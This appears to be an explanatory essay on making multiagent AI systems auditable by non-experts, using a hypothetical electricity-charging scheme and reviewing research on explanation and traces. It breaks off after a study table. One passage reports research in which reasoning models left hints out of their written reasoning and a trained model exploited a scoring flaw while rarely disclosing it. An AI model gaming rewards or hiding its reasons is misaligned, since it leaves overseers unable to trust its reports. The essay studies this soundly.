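# Citizen-auditable multiagent systems: how non-experts can check and change what AI does

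## What citizen-auditable means

A multiagent system is a computer system made up of many interacting programs. It is citizen-auditable if it explains its decisions to the people it affects, most of whom are not experts, and lets them act on what they learn. *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* (Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2023) proposes this as one of four properties that large AI systems need to earn public trust.

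An agent, in this field, is a program that pursues goals by choosing actions for a person or an organisation. A program that watches the price of electricity, estimates when its owner will be home and decides when to heat the house is an agent, while a heating timer that follows a fixed timetable hardly counts as one. In a multiagent system, outcomes arise from several agents, and often people, acting on one another. These outcomes may be ones that nobody chose. If ten thousand heating programs all wait for cheap power at two in the morning, demand jumps at that hour, even though no program had that as its goal. Electricity networks, transport services and emergency response all work this way, with many parties who need to reach decisions together although their interests partly conflict.

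Researchers have studied multiagent systems for decades. Some design rules that lead self-interested parties to serve the common good (mechanism design), some look for ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision (computational social choice), and others work on how agents coordinate. Stein and Yazdanpanah object that this work sidelines citizens, treating them as passive sources of data or as simple rational decision makers. By "citizen" they mean an end user of an AI system or anyone directly affected by it, whatever their expertise or nationality. They chose the word for its democratic associations.

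### Personal agents and scattered data

In Stein and Yazdanpanah's design, citizens control their private data, such as travel or health records, and keep it on a smart device or with a trusted third party. Each citizen has a personal agent that reads the data, learns their preferences, and deals with service providers on their behalf. For example, it can book an autonomous taxi for the morning, run the washing machine when renewable power is cheap, or ask the emergency services for help suited to the citizen's needs.

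Service providers run their own algorithms to allocate rides, set price incentives or dispatch responders. They never see a citizen's full data, and receive at most what a given transaction requires and the citizen's privacy settings permit. A new personal agent has almost no data about its owner and cannot access anyone else's records, so the design includes preference aggregators. These third parties anonymise data from many citizens and share it under transparent, customisable rules, which lets a new agent start from what people generally want.

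All this protects privacy by scattering information, which also makes it harder to audit. A provider cannot see why a household's agent made a request, and a household cannot see what its neighbours' agents requested. Stein and Yazdanpanah do not address this conflict when they discuss auditability. They say that learning a person's preferences quickly, from little data and without asking too many questions, remains an open problem. So personal agents will sometimes misjudge what their owners want.

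In a hypothetical scheme, four households share 30 kWh of overnight charging for their electric cars. An organisation called the operator runs the scheme and can change its rules. Each household's personal agent sends the operator a request and an estimate of how much each kilowatt-hour is worth to the household that night. The operator fills the requests in order of reported value, highest first, until the electricity runs out.

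| Household | Request (kWh) | Value its agent reports (pence per kWh) | Allocation (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The requests total 40 kWh and only 30 kWh is available, so somebody has to go short. On the reported figures, the allocation is worth 12 × 30 + 10 × 25 + 8 × 20 = 770 pence, the most that any division of the 30 kWh could be worth. The operator's program worked as designed, but household D's agent misjudged the value of a kilowatt-hour to D, which is actually 28 pence.

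In the morning, D's household sees only an uncharged car. The cause might be a fault in its own agent, an error in the operator's program, or a rule that worked as intended but that D would think unfair if it knew about it. The result looks the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy from a different party.

### The two demands of auditability

Stein and Yazdanpanah set four requirements for a citizen-centric system. It should be citizen-aware, which means it should have information about individuals' preferences, needs and constraints while respecting their privacy. It should be citizen-beneficial, acting to maximise citizens' utility and offering incentives for socially useful behaviour. It should be citizen-sensitive, making decisions that are fair, inclusive and equitable. It should also be citizen-auditable, explaining its decisions so that stakeholders can take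 part in a continuous feedback loop.

Auditability thus requires both explanations and the loop. The explanations have to be accessible to people without technical training and offer more than "technical annotations on the inputs and outputs of a particular component". They should also convey the system's main purpose. Stein and Yazdanpanah call for such explanations because people cannot monitor or fine-tune a system's behaviour unless they understand the reasoning behind its decisions. They add that the same explanations can be used in computational methods for working out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

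In the charging scheme, "Reported value 10 pence, ranked fourth of four, supply exhausted at rank three" is a component explanation. It describes the inputs, outputs or workings of one part of the system. "The scheme sends scarce night-time electricity to the cars for which it is worth most, and it rated yours lowest" is a purpose explanation. It states what the whole system is meant to achieve and how the decision serves that aim. A household given only the component explanation might not know what the 10 pence was for or why it should matter.

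Citizens can still need the component explanation. After their discussions with outside organisations, Stein and Yazdanpanah matched the two kinds of explanation to different audiences. They assigned "function-oriented" explainability to software developers, who need to know about robustness, accuracy and technical reliability, and "purpose-oriented" transparency to end users, who need to know how the system performs in their own context. They left the relation between the two as a question for research. If an operator applied this division strictly, household D would learn the purpose of the scheme, which it needs to understand the 10 pence figure, but would never see the figure itself, which is where the mistake is.

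The continuous feedback loop is the more ambitious demand. All stakeholders should be able to adapt the overall system to their ethical preferences, including after its release. Authorities set rules to secure safety, but those rules leave a range of lawful behaviour within which people may reasonably want different things. Stein and Yazdanpanah therefore want users to decide how a system behaves within that range, which falls under what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls soft ethics.

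The 2023 proposal describes all stakeholders adapting the overall system in one place and users personalising it to suit their own preferences in another, without distinguishing the two. They are much the same for a heating program in a single house, but not for the four households. D can correct its own agent without asking anyone, but if D wants the operator to give every household an equal share, the change will also affect A, B and C, and A may well object. Stein and Yazdanpanah mention computational social choice elsewhere, as a way of allocating resources that takes everyone's preferences into account, but they do not connect it to the feedback loop or give a procedure for when stakeholders want the shared system to behave in incompatible ways.

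### A research agenda and what came of it

Stein and Yazdanpanah presented the paper in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of AAMAS, the main academic conference on multiagent systems. They did not report on a working system or test anything in it. In a short announcement, *Blue Sky Paper* (2023), their research group, Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS), describes the paper as a "call to action" and lists "enabling auditing" among the open challenges.

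Stein and Yazdanpanah held a workshop in September 2022 to validate the concept behind the agenda, with people from 15 organisations in industry, academia and government. The participants discussed possible uses in clean transport, home energy, voice services and recommendations from trusted contacts, and helped to draw up a list of research opportunities. This is rather weak validation, because it shows that professionals found the idea worth pursuing but not whether a citizen could audit anything. Stein and Yazdanpanah say in a footnote that they also presented the idea to non-expert end users and received feedback, but they do not report what that feedback was.

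The workshop also covered the more familiar kind of auditing, which specialists do. The write-up calls for people to train and audit AI developers and to monitor AI providers, and it proposes that researchers study which existing auditing tools and standards would suit such systems. A citizen-auditable system has to meet a less common requirement, which is that the people it affects can do some of the checking themselves.

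*Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2025), a later paper from the same group, argues that large language models are the pivotal technology for the 2023 vision. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text that can converse in ordinary language. The paper also proposes a framework in which they support citizens' engagement, carry feedback in both directions and keep people involved as the system runs. Household D could ask in its own words why the car is empty, and could tell its agent in the same conversation that the car matters more than the agent had assumed. However, a fluent answer may still misdescribe what produced the allocation. Li and colleagues list better explainability among the challenges ahead, along with modelling individual citizens, safeguarding their interests and improving security.

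The group and its collaborators also run a yearly workshop on citizen-centric multiagent systems, C-MAS, alongside the AAMAS conference, but little work on auditing has appeared there. The eight papers in *Proceedings of the Second International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2024* (Stein, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) cover topics such as reputation in online commerce, privacy conflicts and school segregation, and none mentions auditing in its title. The call for papers for 2025 (Yazdanpanah, 2024, *CFP*) emphasised fairness, trust and explainability, but none of the ten titles in *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025* (Du, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) mentions auditing or explanation.

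One of those ten papers comes close to the subject but doesn't address it. Seoyeong Park and Munindar Singh designed a system that recommends food to households served by food banks, and tested whether a persuasive message would lead people to accept a substitute for what they had asked for. People accepted 62.5% of the time without the message and 63.7% with it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.7). The study's aim matters more here than its result. Park and Singh measured whether a message wins acceptance, but an auditor needs one that makes it possible to refuse for good reasons, and a perfectly persuasive message would do household D serious harm.

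Of the eleven papers in *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026* (Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2026), one deals directly with who owes an explanation to whom. It is by Matteo Baldoni and four colleagues at Italian universities and, like the 2023 paper, presents an argument without an experiment.

The Southampton group has also explored the broader idea of citizen-centred agents with the public. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held in 2024 and 2025. The two smaller workshops had eight and six participants, all members of the public, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. They completed stories about AI agents and used Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper to build models of agents they could imagine, producing 14 artefacts. In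 the largest workshop, 43 people from government, industry, AI research and charities judged whether the imagined agents were feasible and placed them on a timeline from 2025 to 2035.

Two of the difficulties that Schneiders and colleagues report are relevant to auditing. First, participants and researchers did not share a vocabulary, even for "agent" or "artificial intelligence", so the researchers opened with a short introduction, which they acknowledge may have influenced participants. Second, each workshop had new participants, so the members of the public who built the artefacts were absent when the experts assessed them, and the experts' responses did not get back to them. The workshops were design exercises with no running system to check, but a deployed system could also fail to return responses to the people who gave feedback.

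### What an auditor needs

People can use a system without auditing it. Household D uses the charging scheme every night by plugging in a car, and could do so for years without learning that its agent undervalues the charge.

Trusting a system is different again, although Stein and Yazdanpanah present auditability as a means to trust. Trust is an attitude that can be well or badly founded, so an audit that works will sometimes lower it, and should. For another of the 2026 workshop papers, Sam Nallaperuma-Herzberg and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had 30 people talk to both a four-agent emotional-support system and a baseline system. The median score for perceived empathy was 42 for the four-agent system and 30 for the baseline. The researchers conclude that their design improves trust as well as perceived empathy. That may be so, but participants who felt understood were no better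 able than before to tell whether the system's advice was sound.

Supervision is closer to auditing because it also involves looking for faults. But a supervisor has authority over the system and usually answers to the organisation that runs it. An engineer who watches the charging program for the operator, for example, can halt it. Household D can find a fault in the program but has no authority to halt or change it.

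An auditor needs four things: evidence of what the system did, a standard to judge it by, a way to test whether the system met the standard, and someone who must respond to the finding.

For household D, the evidence would include its reported value of 10 pence, the operator's rule and the resulting allocation. The standard for judging that allocation has to come from outside the outcome, because getting nothing is not a fault in itself. Somebody has to come last under a rule that serves the highest value first, but the same result would breach a promise that every car will get at least 3 kWh. A test might involve rerunning the allocation with D's value changed, or comparing many nights to see whether the same households always lose. Without a test, D has only a suspicion. If nobody has to respond to D's complaint, the car may go uncharged again even when the complaint is well supported.

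Baldoni and colleagues contribute most on the need for a response. They model accountability as a relation between an account taker, who is entitled to ask for an account, and an account giver, who is obliged to provide one. Their example is a shared-ride service at peak hours. A traveller's request goes unfilled, and the dispatching agent explains that no vehicle was available. This explanation is correct but nearly useless, because it leaves out the cause. The traveller may have asked for an accessible vehicle, which are scarce; the local authority may have given priority to vulnerable passengers; or traffic may have ruled out a route. The dispatching agent cannot tell the traveller which of these happened because it has only a partial view.

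Baldoni and colleagues propose that designers specify in advance which agents must account to which others. The vehicles' agents must account to the dispatching agent for their faults and delays, the agents that represent public policy must tell it which priorities are in force, and the dispatching agent must account to the traveller's agent for the allocation. When the traveller asks, the dispatching agent can request the other agents' accounts and use them to explain that only accessible vehicles were suitable, one of them had broken down, and the rest had gone to passengers with higher priority.

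This reverses the order of the 2023 proposal. For Stein and Yazdanpanah, explanations come first and make the feedback loop possible, while for Baldoni and colleagues, the duty to give an account comes first and produces good explanations. The second view seems stronger for a system where every party sees only a fragment, because even a good explainer cannot pass on information that nobody was obliged to give it. But the duty only requires agents to give an account. Although Baldoni and colleagues expect that agents may revise their allocation strategies when the accounts reveal a recurring problem, nothing in the relation compels an agent, or the company behind it, to fix anything.

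A full loop for household D has to contain all of the following.

1. The operator explains what the charging scheme is for, which tells D what standard its zero should meet.
2. Someone traces the zero back through the operator's rule and the agents' messages to the reported 10 pence.
3. D's household, with the explanation and the trace in front of it, recognises that something is wrong.
4. Where one household's experience proves too little, users pool their cases and carry out an audit of their own.
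5. D corrects its personal agent, so that the next report reads 28 pence.
6. If the fault lies in serving the highest value first, the households seek a change to the rule that binds all four of them.
7. The operator has to answer what they have found, and has to act on it where it is at fault.

The next night's allocation then gives them something new to check.

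## Explaining what a system is for

The component explanation of household D's empty car is "value 10, output 0 kWh". A purpose explanation also includes the scheme's aim. The scheme serves the households that report the highest value first, and it treats what a household would pay for a kilowatt-hour as a measure of how much the household needs it. The operator chose this aim when it set up the scheme. If D's agent had reported more than 20 pence, D would have received its full 8 kWh.

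D's household knows that a kilowatt-hour was worth 28 pence to it that night, so it can tell from the 20-pence threshold that the report went wrong. Because it also knows the scheme's aim, it can show that the allocation fell short of it. With the correct figure, the operator's program would have given A 12 kWh, D 8 and B 10, worth 12 × 30 + 8 × 28 + 10 × 25 = 834 pence. The allocation it made was worth 770 pence, so the mistake cost the four households 64 pence of value between them. That loss gives the operator a reason of its own to take D's complaint seriously.

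Treating willingness to pay as need raises a different complaint. Suppose D's agent had been right, and 10 pence was all the household could afford, although it needed the car for a hospital appointment. Then there would be no error to correct. D would have to object to the aim itself, and would need to know who chose it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) for the American defence research agency DARPA, takes a relevant distinction from the computer scientist Ed Felten. Some algorithms are too complex for a layperson to follow, while in other cases people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it squares with a legal or moral code. More detail about the components does not help people answer that legal or moral question.

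### What people ask when they ask why

Much of what researchers believe about good explanations comes from studies of how people explain things to one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on the subject. Miller criticizes most builders of explainable AI for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, because the experts who best understand a decision-making program are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

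Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected, which Miller calls the foil. They often leave the foil unspoken. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and colleagues, points out that contrastive explanations can be easier to give. To answer "Why P rather than Q?", the explainer needs to know only what made the difference between P and Q, not every cause of P.

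The difficulty is finding the right foil. D's household may be asking why its car stayed empty when C's did not, and the answer is that C's agent reported 20 pence and D's reported 10. It may be asking why its car stayed empty last night when it charged the night before, and the answer may depend on what the other households requested. Or it may be asking why it got nothing when the operator could have given every household an equal 7.5 kWh. Only this last question requires the operator to explain the scheme's purpose. If that is what D is asking, an answer to either of the other questions could be correct but would not address it.

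Miller also found that people expect an explainer to select one or two causes, and rarely want all of them. This gives the explainer some power over what the listener learns. "Supply ran out before we reached your car" gives a real cause of D's zero but omits the rule that put D last. Statistics make poor explanations unless a cause comes with them, so learning that low-value requests fail on most winter nights would not help D much. Explanations are also social, in that the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe. A household that thinks the scheme is first-come, first-served needs that corrected before the 10 pence can make sense to it. According to Mueller and colleagues, the first two generations of explanation programs, from the 1970s onwards, generally took no account of what their users knew or wanted.

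People readily explain machines by their purposes. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car was doing. In one clip the car slows at a blind corner and stops for pedestrians. In another it brakes hard when a ball rolls into the road. Each participant watched seven of the 14 clips and learned where the car was heading. For each clip, participants described what the car did, explained why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, explained how the situation influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. The researchers call the last three responses teleological (appealing to a purpose), mechanistic and counterfactual explanations.

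Another 382 people then rated the 986 explanations from these three tasks, with five to seven people judging each one. The researchers averaged ratings of satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single measure of quality. Explanations from the purpose task scored slightly higher than the counterfactual ones (a coefficient of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.13), and mechanistic explanations did just as well (0.10).

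The stronger evidence for explaining purpose is that raters judged an explanation better the more they thought it addressed the car's goals, whichever task it came from. This predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature the researchers measured. It made no difference whether the researchers had told the writers that the car drove itself. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained wording such as "in order to" or "to let", which attributes a purpose to the car.

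Counterfactuals such as D's 20-pence threshold can still be useful to citizens. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred counterfactual explanations, and in which such explanations helped them predict what a system would do. In one of these, a program judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, and participants liked to hear how many drinks would have kept the driver under it. The charging rule, with its single threshold, is more like the alcohol program than a car in traffic. The results also do not contradict Miller, because the purpose task included a contrast by asking why the car took these actions over different ones. People also mix these forms freely, and raters found at least two of them in 73% of the explanations.

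A more serious worry is that the participants who wrote the explanations did not know why the car behaved as it did. They inferred its purposes from an animation that the researchers had scripted, so the raters gave high marks to purposes that nobody had checked. Gyevnar and colleagues measured only opinions of the explanations, not whether a teleological explanation helps anyone predict a vehicle's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues list hypotheses that psychologists have supported, including that people will accept an explanation as good even when its reasoning has gaps. Separate evidence addresses whether explanations help people find faults.

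Talk of purpose can also mislead people about who is responsible. If a company explains an accident by what the car "wanted" to do, it draws attention away from the people who designed the car, and Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could do this deliberately. They also suggest that someone refused a loan may reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's monetary goals, not only how a statistical model weighted the application. This kind of explanation is better because it attributes the purpose to the bank, which can answer for it. By the same reasoning, "the scheme wants to help whoever needs power most" is a poor explanation for D, because it leaves out the operator.

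### Recording the purpose when the system is built

The simplest way to explain a program's purpose is to write the explanation by hand and have the program display it. As Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, programmers can then change the code without changing the text, so nothing guarantees that the program does what the text claims. He was working in the early 1980s on expert systems, which give specialist advice by following hand-written rules. His example was a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is even slightly too high.

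The adviser already explained itself by translating its code, and a record of what it had done, into English. These explanations were accurate but not very helpful. A physician could learn that the program cut the dose to three quarters when the patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not why high calcium called for less of the drug. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and junior doctors asked for such reasons. One wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program did not need that fact to get the dose right.

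*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) uses an automatic programmer to write the digitalis adviser and record the reasoning behind it. The programmer starts from a general goal, "administer digitalis", and draws on two stores of knowledge. One holds medical facts, for instance that high calcium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm and that too much digitalis can do the same. The other holds principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to patients who have a condition that makes its harmful effects worse. The programmer matches the principle to the facts, concludes that the adviser must check for high calcium, and breaks that task into smaller ones until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication. The result is a tree of goals with the working program at its tips. When a physician asks why the dose has gone down, XPLAIN traces the current step back up the tree and reports the principle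 and facts that led to it.

An operator could build the charging scheme this way. The top goal would be to share out the night's electricity, and the principle would be to prefer more valuable uses when supply is short. The facts would include the assumption that a household's reported price measures the value of its use. D could find that assumption in the tree and dispute it. The explanation would also be faithful, meaning it would match what produced the decision, because the code would be generated from the stated reasons. It would stay faithful only as long as nobody edited the code separately.

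However, XPLAIN justifies each step by the goal above it, so it cannot justify the top goal. This mattered little in medicine, where the physician and the program share the goal of making the patient better. D and the operator may disagree about the top goal itself, and the tree doesn't record who set it or what else they considered, so the operator would have to add that information. XPLAIN also did not address questions about what a term means. A user in the 1979 trials did not know how to answer when the adviser asked whether a patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing. Households could easily have the same trouble with "value", if some take it to mean what a charge is worth to them and others what they expect to pay.

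Some agents store their goals and their beliefs about the world as they run, and pick a plan that will serve the goals if the beliefs are true. To explain an action, such an agent can look up the goal and beliefs that led to it. D's agent might have the goal of having enough charge for the next day's driving at the lowest cost, and the belief that nobody will drive tomorrow. The 10 pence follows from that goal and belief, and a household with a hospital appointment in the morning will see immediately that the belief is wrong.

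Explanations of this kind suit the way people think. Miller cites research suggesting that people expect an artificial agent to explain itself in the same terms a person would. Knowing an agent's goal also helps people predict what it will do. In Gyevnar and colleagues' example, someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed, so an observer who knows the goal can predict the arrival without knowing the route. But the method recovers only one agent's goal, and D's zero resulted from the operator's program and four households' agents acting together.

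### Asking why not something else

Researchers in automated planning have built contrastive questions into their programs. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a set of goals, and users often want to know why it left one out. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) answer such questions by calculating which goals conflict. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest achievable. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the user could give up to make all the others achievable, without giving up any goal needlessly. For example, if a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to an evening match, but can't do both of the last two, then dinner and the match form a minimal unsolvable subset, and either one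 alone is a minimal correction set.

In the charging scheme, the explanation a household gets depends on which goals are listed. Suppose the goals are that each of the four cars should get everything its agent requested. A, B and C together asked for 32 kWh, which exceeds the supply, though any two of their requests fit within it. This is the only minimal conflict, because A, B and D asked for exactly the 30 kWh available. If D asks why it did not get its full charge, the answer will be that it could have had one without depriving anyone else of theirs. This is correct, because C received only 8 of the 10 kWh it wanted and so had no full charge to lose, but D's electricity would have come out of C's car. If someone adds the goal that C should get at least 8 kWh, the answer becomes that D's full charge conflicts with the other three households' charges taken together. A citizen who receives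 such an answer needs to see which goals it was based on and who listed them.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested their system on 131 people recruited online, who were not selected for knowledge of planning. Participants chose activities for a family's day from 19 possible goals, each worth one to three points. The goals had 224 minimal conflicts between them, and the best achievable score was 27. Participants had 15 minutes and earned a bonus for coming close to that score. One group picked questions from a fixed menu and received answers in set phrases. The other group typed their own questions or clicked on suggested ones in a chat interface, where a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) translated the questions into formal terms and the answers back into ordinary English. The same calculations identified the conflicts for both groups, and neither the planner nor the language model had access to the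 goals' point values.

| Measure | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean time taken, in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Mean number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in plan scores was not statistically significant. People in the chat group, who used the language model, asked half as many questions as the template group, partly because one question in ordinary language ("Can I fit in anything else?") could trigger a series of formal queries. They also gave significantly higher ratings on both questionnaire items about how helpful the explanations were. Within the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more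 from conversation when they engage with it. They may be right, but participants chose how much to ask, and the keener ones may have planned better anyway.

In a pilot study, lay users struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggested ones. In the main study, these made up 61.7% of the questions the chat group asked, and one frequent suggestion, about whether any more goals would fit, seems to have shaped what people asked overall. This matters for auditing because an operator that writes the suggestions for its own scheme will strongly influence which of the scheme's faults users find. It could suggest "Can I get more tomorrow?" and leave out "Who decided that price should come first?", which is a much riskier question for the operator.

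The study's researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 of them correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the answers were correct, which they considered outside the scope of the paper. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations that people rated as more helpful were accurate.

This design at least lets an auditor compare the prose with the formal answer behind it. If an operator simply asks a language model to explain the scheme to D, there may be no formal answer to compare. The model will produce a plausible purpose whether or not it has access to the rule. Stored text could already drift away from the code, and this problem is worse when the model writes new text for every user. Mueller and colleagues predicted in 2019 that builders of newer systems would have to relearn many of the lessons of the early ones, and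 that matching the language of an explanation to the real decision process would keep causing trouble.

### Checking a stated purpose

A stated purpose can be wrong without anyone having lied. The operator may have described its scheme accurately at the start and later changed the program to bring in more revenue. A system that learns from data may have no written purpose at all. Developers choose a measure of success and adjust the system until it scores well, but nobody writes down what the system has learned to pursue. D's agent, for example, might be described as one that "learns what your household needs" when its training rewarded it for lowering bills. That reward would encourage it to report 10 pence.

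Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reveal their purposes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

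These figures describe models from early 2025 and should not be applied to later ones. They also come from hints so simple that a model can use them without working anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the exercise later that year with hints that a model could use only by reasoning through them, and found that the written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Together, the results suggest that written reasoning is good evidence that the factors it mentions played a part, especially in hard problems, but does not reliably rule out others. The possible omissions matter most for D, because an explanation could accurately list the household's driving habits and still leave out the reward for lower bills.

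A sounder approach is to treat the stated purpose as a hypothesis and test its predictions. The night on which D got nothing is a poor test because too many rules fit it. The four households would get 12, 10, 8 and 0 kWh if the system served the highest reported value first, but also if it served the largest request first, with B ahead of C in a tie, or served households in the order they joined, if that order was alphabetical. An auditor needs a new night on which these rules would give different allocations. Suppose A asks for 10 kWh at 15 pence, B for 8 at 25, C for 12 at 20 and D for 9 at 28, and the supply is still 30 kWh.

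| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported value first | 1 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Largest request first | 10 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Order of joining | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

The three rules now give D three different amounts, so D's own meter reading is enough to tell them apart. But to predict those amounts, D would need to know what the other households had requested, which the scheme keeps private. Someone with access to all the requests would have to do the calculation or give D the predictions.

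Revenue is a harder case. If households pay what their agents report, the operator's income equals the total reported value. An operator that pursues only income will then make exactly the same allocations as one that wants the electricity to go where it is worth most, so an auditor can't tell them apart however many nights it examines. The allocations can differ only when what households pay differs from the value their agents report. Suppose D is on a social tariff that caps its price at 12 pence, while its agent still reports a value of 28. On the night in the table, an operator pursuing value would still give D 9 kWh, while one pursuing income would rank D last, serve the other three in full and leave D with nothing.

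An auditor can also work in the opposite direction and ask which objective would make the observed behaviour the best choice, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Stein and Yazdanpanah suggest it as a way for personal agents to learn what their owners want, but an auditor could also apply it to an operator. It runs into a similar problem. Suppose the program gives household *i* an amount *x*<sub>i</sub> to maximise the sum of *f*(*v*<sub>i</sub>) × *x*<sub>i</sub>, where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the household's reported value and *f* is the weight the program gives that value. As long as *f* is positive and rises with *v*, the best choice is always to serve the highest value first. A program that gives 30 pence barely more weight than 25 will therefore make the same allocations as one that gives it ten times more. Even a program that gives every household the same weight, whatever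 its reported value, fits the data, since every way of handing out the full 30 kWh is then equally good.

These differences have no visible effect while the program only ranks households, but they would matter if the operator gave it a new kind of decision, such as how much to spend on extra electricity for whichever household comes last. D's agent faced the same problem when it tried to learn about D. A household that often leaves its car unplugged may rarely need a full battery, or may just forget to plug it in, and an agent that observes only when the car is plugged in cannot tell which.

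More observations of the same kind will not settle such cases, so the auditor needs the operator's specification, its tariffs and, for a learned system, the measure of success that the developers used in training. The auditor can use these to identify plausible rival objectives, then find or set up a case in which one of them would lead to a different result from the stated purpose. Under D's capped tariff, for example, pursuing income and pursuing value lead to different results.

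## Tracing an outcome through many agents

A household can receive a correct explanation of every program in the charging scheme and still not learn why its car is empty. D's agent reported 10 pence on the assumption that nobody would drive the next day, so the operator's program served D last. Now suppose A's household is away one night and sends no request, while the others ask for the same as before. B, C and D together need only 28 of the 30 kWh, so D gets its full 8 kWh. D's agent and the operator's program behaved as they had before, so their explanations would be the same and can't account for the difference. The difference came from how much electricity the other requests left over, which depends on all the agents together.

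The same problem arises when the ten thousand heating programs all wait for cheap power at two in the morning and demand jumps. "It waited for the cheapest hour" correctly explains what each program did, but it would be just as correct if only one program had waited and demand had never jumped, so it doesn't explain the jump.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, say the difficulty arises because researchers developed the usual explanation methods for single, static models. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, study how a model's outputs depend on its inputs without examining its internal workings. In a system of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a small early error can spread through every task that depends on it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers have to build in ways to explain the system from the start. They base this on a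 literature review and did not test it, but the two nights above support one of their points, that somebody has to record what passed between the agents.

### What a trace has to hold

That record, the trace, stores what each agent received, sent and did. For the night D's car stayed empty, the trace would need at least these entries.

| Entry | Example from the charging scheme | What an auditor could not do without it |
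|---|---|---|
| Messages, with sender, recipient and time | D's request reached the operator at 18:02 | Tell a lost or late request from a low-ranked one |
| Reported preferences and their basis | 8 kWh at 10 pence, because nobody will drive tomorrow | See that D's own agent was mistaken |
| The rule and its version | Highest reported value first, no minimum, version 3 | Check the allocation against the rule in force that night |
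| Actions | 0 kWh allocated, 0 kWh delivered | Tell a broken charger from a bad allocation |
| Human approvals | D's household switched on automatic reporting in March | Tell a person's decision from a program's |

The trace should also preserve what each agent saw at the time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had experts look for the decisive mistakes in failed runs of multiagent systems. When an agent's web search failed, the experts had to visit each site themselves to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This check only works while the sites stay the same. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), the TraceElephant benchmark has since shown that full traces, and environments in which people can reproduce a run, make the cause of a failure easier to find.

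In the charging scheme, no single party has all the entries. D's agent stores its belief about tomorrow's driving, and the operator stores the rule and everyone's requests. The duties to give an account that Baldoni and colleagues propose matter here because somebody has to join these pieces. The operator also has an interest in what its records show. If each household's agent keeps a copy of every request it sends and every reply it receives, D can at least check the operator's record of their exchange against its own.

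### From a full record to a readable one

A complete trace is usually too long for anyone to read. A single run can take over a hundred steps, each with its own messages, reasoning and results, so a reader needs a summary.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) arranges the record in three layers. The top layer is a table of the system's plans, with the actions in each plan, their status, the agents involved and whether they made progress. The reader can open an action to see its operations, and open an operation to see the original log. To fill in the upper layers, DiLLS prompts the system with structured questions about its plans and progress, because logs often omit them. It then summarises the operations.

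The researchers tested DiLLS with 12 people who had all developed multiagent systems. Each participant had 20 minutes to find faults in one failed run using DiLLS, and 20 minutes to do the same for a different run using a plain chronological log. The runs came from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one program directs four specialised agents.

| Measure | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
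| Mean number of failures reported | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Mean confidence in the findings, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures reported by all three people who examined the same run | 20% | 58% |

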